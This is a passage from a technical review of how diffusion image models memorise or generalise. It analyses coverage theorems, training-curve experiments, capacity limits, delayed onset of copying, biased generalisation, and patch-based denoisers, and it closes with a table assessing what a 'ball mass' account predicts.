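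The argument requires the surrogate to put little probability near training points. Shen and colleagues describe its density as "uniformly comparable" to the true one, which would mean bounds in both directions, but their coverage theorem gives only the lower one. Their estimate of the sliding does lead to an upper bound. If no point slides by more than 0.25, a sample can end within r of a training point only if its exact projection was within r + 0.25 of that point. With a spacing of 0.50, and setting aside the blurring and samples that start far from the manifold, the fraction of such samples is at most about

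((r + 0.25)/0.50)²⁰

This is 0.004% for r = 0.05, so close copies would be rare. At r = 0.25, half the spacing, the bound is 100% and rules nothing out. If β is above 4, the sliding shrinks relative to the spacing as n grows, so the bound eventually becomes useful when r is any fixed fraction (below 1) of the spacing.

The coverage theorem applies to the surrogate, and Hellinger closeness does not extend it to every ball under the model. In the example, a ball of radius 0.25 has a true probability of roughly 10⁻¹², while H² is about 10⁻⁵, so the model could assign that ball no probability without violating the bound. Hellinger closeness does guarantee coverage of most of the manifold, because the model assigns at least half the surrogate's probability to any region whose surrogate probability is at least about 12H². The model may therefore have holes, but their total probability under the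 surrogate is small.

### What the constants hide

The bound on H² for the noised training set contains the factor

2^(D/2) · exp(17R²/(2t₀))

where R is the radius of a ball that contains the data. For D = 3,072, the first part alone is about 10⁴⁶². Most of this comes from the method of proof. For Gaussian data of variance s² on a flat k-dimensional surface, a direct calculation bounds the expected H² by (1 + s²/t₀)ᵏ/n, which doesn't involve D at all.

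The choice of t₀ is a bigger problem. Shen and colleagues set it to a quarter of the lower bound on the reach. Because t₀ is a variance and the reach is a length, the rule's effect depends on the units. For a sphere of radius 1 it gives t₀ = 0.25, and in 3,072 dimensions noise of that variance puts a point about 28 from the sphere. The projection is guaranteed to be well defined only within a distance of 1, and the scores in their class are zero at any point more than half the reach from every training point. Almost every sample would therefore stay where the noise had put it. The coverage constant c includes the probability that the noise is short enough, which is below 10⁻⁴⁶⁰⁰ here.

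Less noise solves this problem but requires a much larger training set. To keep noisy points within a quarter of the reach in 3,072 dimensions, the noise standard deviation can be at most 0.0045. By the collapse formula, a 20-dimensional sphere of radius 1 would then need more than 10³³ training points to keep the empirical score from collapsing at that noise level.

This conflict may be a weakness of the proof rather than of diffusion models. Random noise is spread across almost every direction off the manifold, and Lyu and colleagues show that their averaging step removes this noise even when it is longer than the manifold's reach. A coverage proof that used the randomness in the same way might avoid the conflict.

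The constant c also includes the factor 6⁻ᵏ, which is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for k = 20, and the probability that the noise along the manifold is shorter than a fraction of the sliding distance. That distance shrinks as n grows, so c does too, but the definition of coverage requires c to be constant. Shen and colleagues remark that a length comparable to the reach could replace the sliding distance. But noise that long would carry points out of the small ball, and the proof counts only points that start in the ball and stay there. Counting the points that the noise carries in from outside should repair the argument, because they replace the ones that leave.

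### A score class built around projection

The most important assumption is the form of the score at low noise. Members of the class have to satisfy several conditions:

- The function η obeys ‖∇η‖² = 2η, as half a squared distance does, and is zero at every training point.
- At each training point, η is flat in exactly k directions, and these lie within a fixed angle of a rough estimate of the manifold's own directions.
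- The derivatives of η up to order β stay below fixed limits.
- At the edge of the region around the training points, the pull is inwards.

A model that copies has η equal to half the squared distance to the nearest training point. This η satisfies the first condition almost everywhere, but it is not flat in any direction at a training point and has a kink midway between two training points. The class therefore excludes copying at low noise, where copying normally happens. We must still prove that the surface is in the right place.

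The theorem's assumption about rough training adds almost nothing. Every surface in the class passes through the training points, so a noisy version of a training point is at least as close to the surface as to the original point. The score's norm is therefore at most ‖z‖/√t, where z is the added noise, and the denoising loss is at most 4D/t. Every member of the class thus meets the training condition with constant 4D, and the condition allows any constant. The result follows almost entirely from the restriction to this class, because two sufficiently smooth surfaces through the same closely spaced points cannot be far apart.

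With β = 8, the fast rate relies on fitting the surface locally by polynomials of degree 7. In 20 variables, such a polynomial has 888,030 coefficients, so a neighbourhood must contain about that many training points to determine it. When n is a million, that is nearly the whole dataset, and the neighbourhood's radius is about twice the spacing. Using this radius in place of the spacing would multiply the surface error of 0.004 by more than 200 and raise the coverage scale from 0.25 to about 1, which is coarser than the spacing.

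The class also requires the true value of k, which is uncertain for real images and is not given to networks in training. A surface with too few dimensions cannot pass smoothly through dense data, and one with too many would let samples vary in directions in which real images do not. Shen and colleagues regard the class as the main restriction of their theory and propose looking for explicit network designs with the same property.

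### Evidence from training curves

They believe that networks resemble the class because of an experiment with rotations of five-dimensional space. Each rotation is a matrix of 25 numbers, and the rotations form a manifold with k = 10. They trained networks in six configurations, ranging from a large network with 50 training matrices to a smaller one with 1,000. During training they recorded the samples' distance from the manifold, the fraction of memorised samples, and the angle between the learned score and the direction of the nearest point on the manifold.

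The samples' distance from the manifold fell quickly, and the learned score soon pointed towards the manifold. Copying stayed low at first and rose later in the configurations prone to it, so there was a period when samples were both close to the manifold and new. The order of events within a single run is the strongest evidence here. Comparisons between configurations are harder to interpret because dataset size, network size, number of steps and several other settings all changed together.

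The measure of copying is a looser version of the one-third rule, with a threshold of 1/2 on the ratio of squared distances. It is reasonable for this manifold because only about 3% of a perfect model's samples would count as copies when k = 10.

The angle is less informative because a copying score also points roughly towards the manifold. At a noisy version of a training point, the cosine of the angle between the copying score and the direction to the manifold is about √((D − k)/D), which is 0.77 for these rotations. For images with D = 3,072 and k = 20, it would be 0.997, so the angle could hardly distinguish a network that had learned the manifold from one that had stored its training set.

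The experiment also generates samples differently from the theory. The theory uses a random sampler above t₀ and a deterministic one below it, but the experiment used random steps at all 16 noise levels, then replaced each output with the nearest exact rotation before evaluating it. The curves support the claim that these networks learn the manifold before they copy training points. They do not show whether the low-noise score belongs to the class, or whether the samples cover the manifold at a scale finer than the spacing between training points. Testing coverage would require counting samples in small balls between the training points, which is feasible for rotations because their true distribution is known.

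## What trained networks do

A network that followed the empirical score of 50,000 photographs would copy them, according to the collapse formula, but most networks trained on that many don't. Researchers have proposed that the networks are too small, that training stops too soon, or that the architecture prevents copying. Experiments on these proposals also test how far ball mass can predict the behaviour of real models.

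### How many images a network can store

Gu and colleagues trained EDM, a standard diffusion model with about 56 million parameters, on subsets of CIFAR-10 and applied the one-third rule to 10,000 samples from each trained model. No samples were flagged as copies when the model was trained on all 50,000 images, but more than 90% were after 40,000 passes over 1,000 images. Gu and colleagues define a model's effective memorisation as the largest training set size n at which at least 90% of its samples are copies, and they measured it at three image sizes.

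| Image size | D | Effective memorisation | Pixel values in that many images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 3,072 | about 1,000 | 3.1 million |
| 16 by 16 | 768 | just over 4,000 | 3.1 million |
| 8 by 8 | 192 | about 8,000 | 1.5 million |

Ball mass alone would suggest that copying fades at a smaller n for smaller images, which is the opposite of the observed trend. Shrinking images can't add directions in which they vary, and a smaller k puts more training images in a ball of a given relative size. The false alarm rate of the one-third rule can't explain the trend either, since it is only 0.4% even for k = 5. The last column suggests that the network can store only a limited amount of detail, though three image sizes are too few to establish this.

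The variety of the images had a similar effect. When Gu and colleagues drew the same number of training images from more classes, the network memorised slightly fewer of them. This seems to conflict with Merger and Goldt's finding that models copy isolated images most, because more varied images lie farther apart. Both findings can hold if capacity limits how closely the network follows the empirical score, while local density determines which images it copies.

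Capacity depends on more than the number of parameters. Widening the network to 219 million parameters raised its effective memorisation to about 5,000 images. Adding layers also raised it at first, but the deepest version, with 138 million parameters, reached only 1,000 to 2,000 images. With a training set of 1,000 images, strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) cut the share of generated images that were copies from 92% to 14%.

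Labels had the largest effect on copying. With 5,000 images, the share of copies rose from about 10% to over 90% when Gu and colleagues gave each image one of 1,000 labels at random. When they gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images its own label, more than 65% of the samples were copies. Ball mass predicts this change, as it does for specific prompts, because only five training images share each label in the first case and each label has only one image in the second. Each label also adds some parameters to the network, so capacity isn't quite constant across the comparison.

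### Two networks with no training images in common

Another way to test for memorisation is to train two networks on separate data. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues removed duplicates from CelebA, trained pairs of U-Nets on subsets with no image in common, and started both samplers from the same noise. With up to 100 images per subset, each network reproduced its own training images. With 1,000, the samples resembled training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that no longer resembled their training images.

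The second network is a control for the first when measuring ball mass. Let q₁ and q₂ be the distributions the two networks generate, and let B be a ball around one of the first network's training images. The second network was not trained on that image, so q₂(B) reflects only what it learned about faces in general. The difference q₁(B) − q₂(B) estimates the extra probability that comes from the first network's own training set, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical. Comparing samples can't show that the distributions agree on every small ball, because a network that copied a training image once in 10,000 samples would barely change the average similarity. The comparison also doesn't reveal errors that both networks share.

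Networks pass through an intermediate stage between copying and producing good new samples. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, measured each sample's distance to the nearest training image and to the nearest other sample. Some samples were far from every training image but had near-duplicates among the other samples. Pham calls them spurious, after the false memories that form when a memory network stores too many patterns. Their share peaked at training-set sizes between the copying and generalising regimes, and wider networks moved the whole transition to larger training sets. Like Kim and Lee's malign generalisation, spurious samples reflect excess probability in a small ball that contains no training point.

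### When memorising gives the lower training loss

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, try to predict the transition from the training loss. Their data come from K well-separated Gaussian clusters in D dimensions, with variance σ² in every direction. Their model is the exact denoiser for a mixture of M Gaussians rather than a U-Net, and training can adjust the Gaussians' centres and common variance. The model can represent the true distribution when M = K and store every training point when M = n.

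They compare two reference models with the best possible training loss, which the full empirical score achieves:

- The generalising model knows the true clusters but not the individual training points. Its excess loss is about Dσ²/(1 + ψσ²), where ψ is the ratio of signal to noise.
- The partially memorising model stores M training points exactly and ignores the others. For a point it has not stored, it returns a stored one, typically from the same cluster. Two points from one cluster are a squared distance of about 2Dσ² apart, so its excess loss is at most about (1 − M/n) · 2Dσ².

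The hypothesis is that a trained model memorises when the second loss is lower. Setting the two equal, with the factor of 2, gives

M/n = 1 − ½ · average of 1/(1 + ψσ²)

where the average runs over noise levels. The dimension cancels, and the number of components needed for memorisation is proportional to n. In trained models, the transition came at M ≈ 4n/5 across different values of n, D and K, within one or two components.

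The proportionality is good evidence for the hypothesis. The value 4/5 is weaker evidence, because Buchanan and colleagues fitted the weighting of the noise levels to some observed transitions before testing it on others. They leave intrinsic dimension to future work. If each cluster varied in only k directions, k would replace D in both losses and cancel again. But for small k, the nearest stored point would be much closer than a random member of the cluster, so the formula would overstate the memorising model's loss. That loss would then depend on ball mass, which determines how close the nearest point is.

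### Why copying starts later with more data

A network with enough capacity to copy its training images may not train for long enough to do so. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale CelebA portraits. Image quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. Copies, by the one-third rule, began to appear after about 300 steps per training image. With 1,024 images, this left about 200,000 steps during which the samples were both good and new. With fewer than about 330 images, the network starts copying before its samples reach their best quality.

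Wider networks reached both stages sooner, by about the same factor. At n = 32,768, the losses on training and test images were still close after 11 million steps, although at 300 steps per image memorisation would have begun at about 10 million. The training set may have been close to the size above which this network lacks the capacity to memorise at all.

Gu and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes over the data, so models with larger training sets also trained for more steps. Copying still declined as the training sets grew, and this can't be only because memorisation takes more steps to begin on larger sets. But "effective memorisation" still depends on the length of training, and longer training might raise it.

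The spacing between images can't explain the later onset, because with k = 35, doubling n shortens the spacing by only 2% but doubles the number of steps before copying begins. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) traces the delay to training's repeated use of each image with different noise. The paper studies very wide networks whose weights barely change during training. For such a network, a matrix records how much a training step on one noisy image changes the output for another. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern across the training data, and the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

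Suppose each of n images appears with m different draws of noise. All nm noisy images contribute to a feature of the whole distribution, spread over D directions, so its eigenvalue is of order nm/D. Only one image's m noisy versions contribute to a pattern specific to that image's noise, so its eigenvalue is of order m. The time to learn a pattern with eigenvalue λ is proportional to nm/(Dλ). The time to learn the general features therefore doesn't depend on n, while the time to memorise is of order n/D.

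With m = 1, as in ordinary supervised learning, the group of small eigenvalues for image-specific noise is absent. Urfin and colleagues found both groups in U-Nets trained on CelebA, whose weights change during training. A penalty aimed at the group associated with memorisation suppressed copying, which is stronger evidence that this group causes copying than the matching timescales are. Their main theorem assumes that n is much larger than D and that the data are a linear mixture of independent variables, so it doesn't show how the timescale depends on the intrinsic dimension of a curved manifold.

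### Samples drift towards training points while the test loss improves

Developers often stop training when the loss on held-out images is lowest. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) found that stopping then can be too late to avoid bias towards the training data. They trained 15 networks on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA portraits and compared the samples the networks generated from the same noise. The samples first became more alike, then began to diverge well before the held-out loss reached its minimum. At the minimum, the networks also treated noisy versions of their own training images differently from those of new images. The one-third rule flagged fewer than one sample in a thousand on average, but this is weak evidence against copying because the rule misses most loose copies when k is large.

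Garnier-Brun and colleagues compared the models with the true distribution using artificial sequences of 16 symbols. A tree of rules generates the sequences, so the exact score is computable and new samples from the true distribution are easy to draw. For each sequence, they measured the share of symbols that match its nearest training sequence. With 12,000 training sequences, the distribution of this overlap for generated sequences came closest to that for true samples well before the test loss was lowest. After that, the generated sequences became too similar to the training data.

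For the artificial sequences, this bias means that the model assigns the union of small balls around the training points more than its true probability. When Garnier-Brun and colleagues added noise to a sequence and let the model remove it, the model recovered training sequences more often than new ones, so the excess doesn't come only from over-representing common kinds of sequence.

But the bias may not count as copying as Bhattacharjee and colleagues define it, because the comparison of overlaps does not show how large the excess is in any one ball or which training points are responsible. A twofold excess would be a bias but would not meet a threshold of λ = 20. The evidence for the portraits is less direct, because there was no set of fair samples to compare with, and two networks can disagree because of errors unrelated to closeness to their training images.

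The test loss can improve even as a model becomes biased. Garnier-Brun and colleagues split the loss into the model's error relative to the exact denoiser and a term that rewards guessing the particular example behind the noise. The second term averages to zero on new data, so it doesn't penalise the bias, but on training data it falls as the bias grows. The gap between training and test loss should therefore reveal the bias before the test loss reaches its minimum.

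The bias also occurs without a neural network. Garnier-Brun and colleagues tested a simple estimate made of blurred copies of the training sequences, and it was already biased at the amount of blur that gave the lowest test loss. Achilli and colleagues found something similar for the empirical score, which fits best after collapse.

In the trained models, the bias began when the data could no longer support learning the next level of the rules. The rules have four levels, and symbols far apart depend on each other only through the higher ones. A short block of symbols has few variants, so a training set contains many examples of each, but it contains few examples of most long combinations. Models trained on 5,000 sequences came closest to an exact denoiser that uses two levels, and models trained on 12,000 came closest to one that uses three. Both groups then improved further by relying on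 individual training sequences. With 70,000 sequences, the models approached the full four-level denoiser and the bias was negligible.

### When each pixel sees only a patch

The same reasoning applies to images. Suppose each pixel's denoiser uses only a small patch around the pixel. It compares the noisy patch with the same patch in every training image, weights the images accordingly, and returns the weighted average of that pixel's value. This is the empirical score restricted to local patches. Pixels in different parts of the picture can match different training images, so the result can be new. If a picture had four independent regions, 1,000 training images would allow 10¹² combinations.

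*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* predicts when such a model stops generalising. Let I be the mutual information between the noisy patch and the clean image. The pixel's weight is spread over about n · e^(−I) training images when I is below ln n, and nearly all of it is on one image when I is above ln n. Here e^(−I) acts as the fraction of training images whose patch could plausibly have produced the noisy one, so n · e^(−I) is like the expected count in a ball. The transition comes when that count falls to 1, as in the collapse formula for whole images.

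A patch can vary in fewer ways than a whole image, so its effective dimension is lower. The table applies the collapse formula to 50,000 examples, with standard deviation 1 in each direction of variation. The last column gives the expected number of examples in a ball whose radius is half the overall spread, assuming the ball holds a probability mass of roughly 2⁻ᵏ.

| Directions in which the view varies | Noise level at collapse | Expected examples in the ball |
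|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1.08 | 0.0000015 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 49 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1,600 |

If the whole image varies in 35 directions and a patch in five, the patch can guide denoising down to about a ninth of the noise level that the whole image can. But lower noise reveals finer detail, so a patch of fixed size eventually identifies its training image. The patch therefore has to shrink during generation. If the pixels were independent with standard deviation s, each would provide ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²) nats of information at noise level σ. With 50,000 images, the largest patch that doesn't identify its training image would be 19 pixels wide at σ = 4s, 5.6 at σ = s and 2.8 at σ = s/4. Neighbouring pixels in real images share some information, so the true limits are larger.

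At high noise, the critical width grows in proportion to σ√(ln n), so going from 5,000 to 50,000 images widens it by only 13%. In one demonstration with σ = 1, a patch 7 pixels wide gave the best results. With a width of 5 the model denoised both training and test images poorly, and with a width of 15 it restored the training image perfectly but failed on the test image.

Avoiding memorisation is useful only if the patch is also large enough to denoise well. In natural images, the power at spatial frequency f falls roughly as f^(−(2 − ε)), with ε between 0.1 and 0.3. From this, *An exact information theory* derives that ln n must grow as the image's side length to the power ε. If ε were zero, larger images would need no more data. With ε = 0.2, going from 32 to 1,024 pixels a side doubles ln n, which would turn 50,000 images into 2.5 billion. This is still far less than if the increase were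 exponential in the number of pixels.

On artificial data, the measured spread of 5-by-5 patches' weight over the training images followed the predicted curves. For CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the theory gives only an upper bound on the information, so those tests are less exact.

Patch models also predict what some trained networks generate. Individual images from U-Nets and diffusion transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image, agreed most closely with the patch model's predictions after 10 to 30 passes over the data, with r² around 0.9. The agreement then declined slowly. U-Nets can memorise whole images after long training on small sets, so they seem to behave like patch models only early in training. By contrast, earlier work found that small, purely convolutional networks match patch models even when fully trained.

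In the theory's sense, a network can also memorise without copying a whole image. If each patch follows a single training image but distant patches follow different ones, the picture is a patchwork far from every training image. Measuring probability in balls around whole training images would miss this kind of memorisation, but using balls in the space of patches would reveal it.

The skip connections in a U-Net, which pass detail directly from early layers to late ones, also affect memorisation. Gu and colleagues found that over 90% of a network's outputs could still be copies with only one skip connection, as long as it was at full resolution. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that networks are biased towards wave-like patterns that follow the shapes in an image, even when these patterns don't suit the data. They trained networks on artificial images from low-dimensional manifolds, where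 the best denoiser at low noise keeps only the directions along the manifold. The networks came close to this but also kept part of the input in extra directions made of the wave-like patterns. A model that memorises has the opposite error and keeps too few directions.

### What does a network learn before it memorises?

Marion and Wu argue that practical models don't memorise largely because training stops early and the onset of memorisation is delayed linearly as the number of training images grows. They want research to turn to what models learn before memorisation, and how their samples come to be both new and faithful to the data. They support their argument with experiments on U-Nets with 3 million to 201 million parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. They define the onset of memorisation as the point where the test loss separates from the training loss, and found that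 the training time needed to reach it was proportional to the number of images. Training on more images also improved the best samples produced before that point. Larger networks memorised sooner but produced better samples before they did.

A simple ratio of capacity to data can't account for both effects of network size. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also improved the samples, which suggests that the path of training matters as well as the functions the network can represent. Marion and Wu can't explain why the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again during training, for both training and test images. They looked for a cause in the losses at separate noise levels but found no pattern, and the effect did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet.

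Marion and Wu's results on batch size are hard to reconcile with those of Bonnaire and colleagues. In Marion and Wu's runs, the number of steps before memorisation was proportional to n divided by the batch size, so each image had appeared about the same number of times by then, whatever the value of n. Bonnaire and colleagues rejected repetition as the explanation because the delay remained proportional to n even when every step used the whole training set, so the number of appearances before memorisation grew with n. The two groups used different optimisers and very different batch sizes, which may explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, extrapolating the linear law to much larger datasets is risky.

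Some images can be memorised even when the average onset of memorisation is late. At 300 steps per image, a dataset of 160 million images would reach that onset after 48 billion steps, yet Stable Diffusion reproduces some images that have many duplicates in its training data. The onset can also depend on how it is measured. Marion and Wu take the absence of a gap between training and test loss as evidence that samples are new, and the work on biased generalisation supports using the appearance of that gap to mark the onset, rather than the later minimum of the test loss.

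Marion and Wu also doubt that density estimation theorems, which bound a model's distance from the true distribution, can explain why diffusion models work in practice. These theorems usually assume that the network reaches the lowest training loss within a limited class of functions, but real networks can represent the empirical score and copy training points if they train for long enough. Defenders of the theorems can reply that a network stopped early may behave like a member of a limited class. The coverage theorem of Shen and colleagues takes this approach, with a very restrictive class. Defenders would still have to show that training leads networks into such a class.

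A second reply is that judging what a model has learned requires comparing it with the true distribution, as density estimation does. The rates can also distinguish learning from copying, because in the result of Lyu and colleagues the error of a good estimate shrinks faster with n than the error of a model that only copies. But for k = 35 and n = 50,000, with all constants set to 1, these errors are 0.57 and 0.73 respectively. Unknown constants could easily hide such a small difference, so Marion and Wu's objection has force for photographs even where the theorems are correct.

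### What ball mass predicts

Ball mass can predict how much a model copies once we know how widely the model spreads each training point's probability. It doesn't predict that width from the network, dataset and length of training, so it works better for comparing images within one model than for comparing different models.

| Observation | Does ball mass predict it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies isolated images more than crowded ones | Yes | Fewer training points share a ball |
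| Random or unique labels cause copying | Yes | Fewer images compete under each label |
| Patch models generalise at noise levels where the full empirical score copies | Yes | A patch has a lower effective dimension |
| Networks trained on separate data generate the same images | It permits this | Broad, overlapping bumps would give similar densities, but nothing in the account makes a network learn them |
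| Samples move closer to training points while the test loss falls | It permits this | A better average fit can come with excess probability near the training points |
| The onset of copying is proportional to n | No | The spacing barely changes with n when k is large |
| Networks memorise more images at lower resolution | No, it suggests the reverse | The limit seems to be storage |
| Larger networks copy sooner but produce better samples first | No | The account has no term for network size |
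| Distance to real images falls, rises and falls again | No | The cause is unknown |
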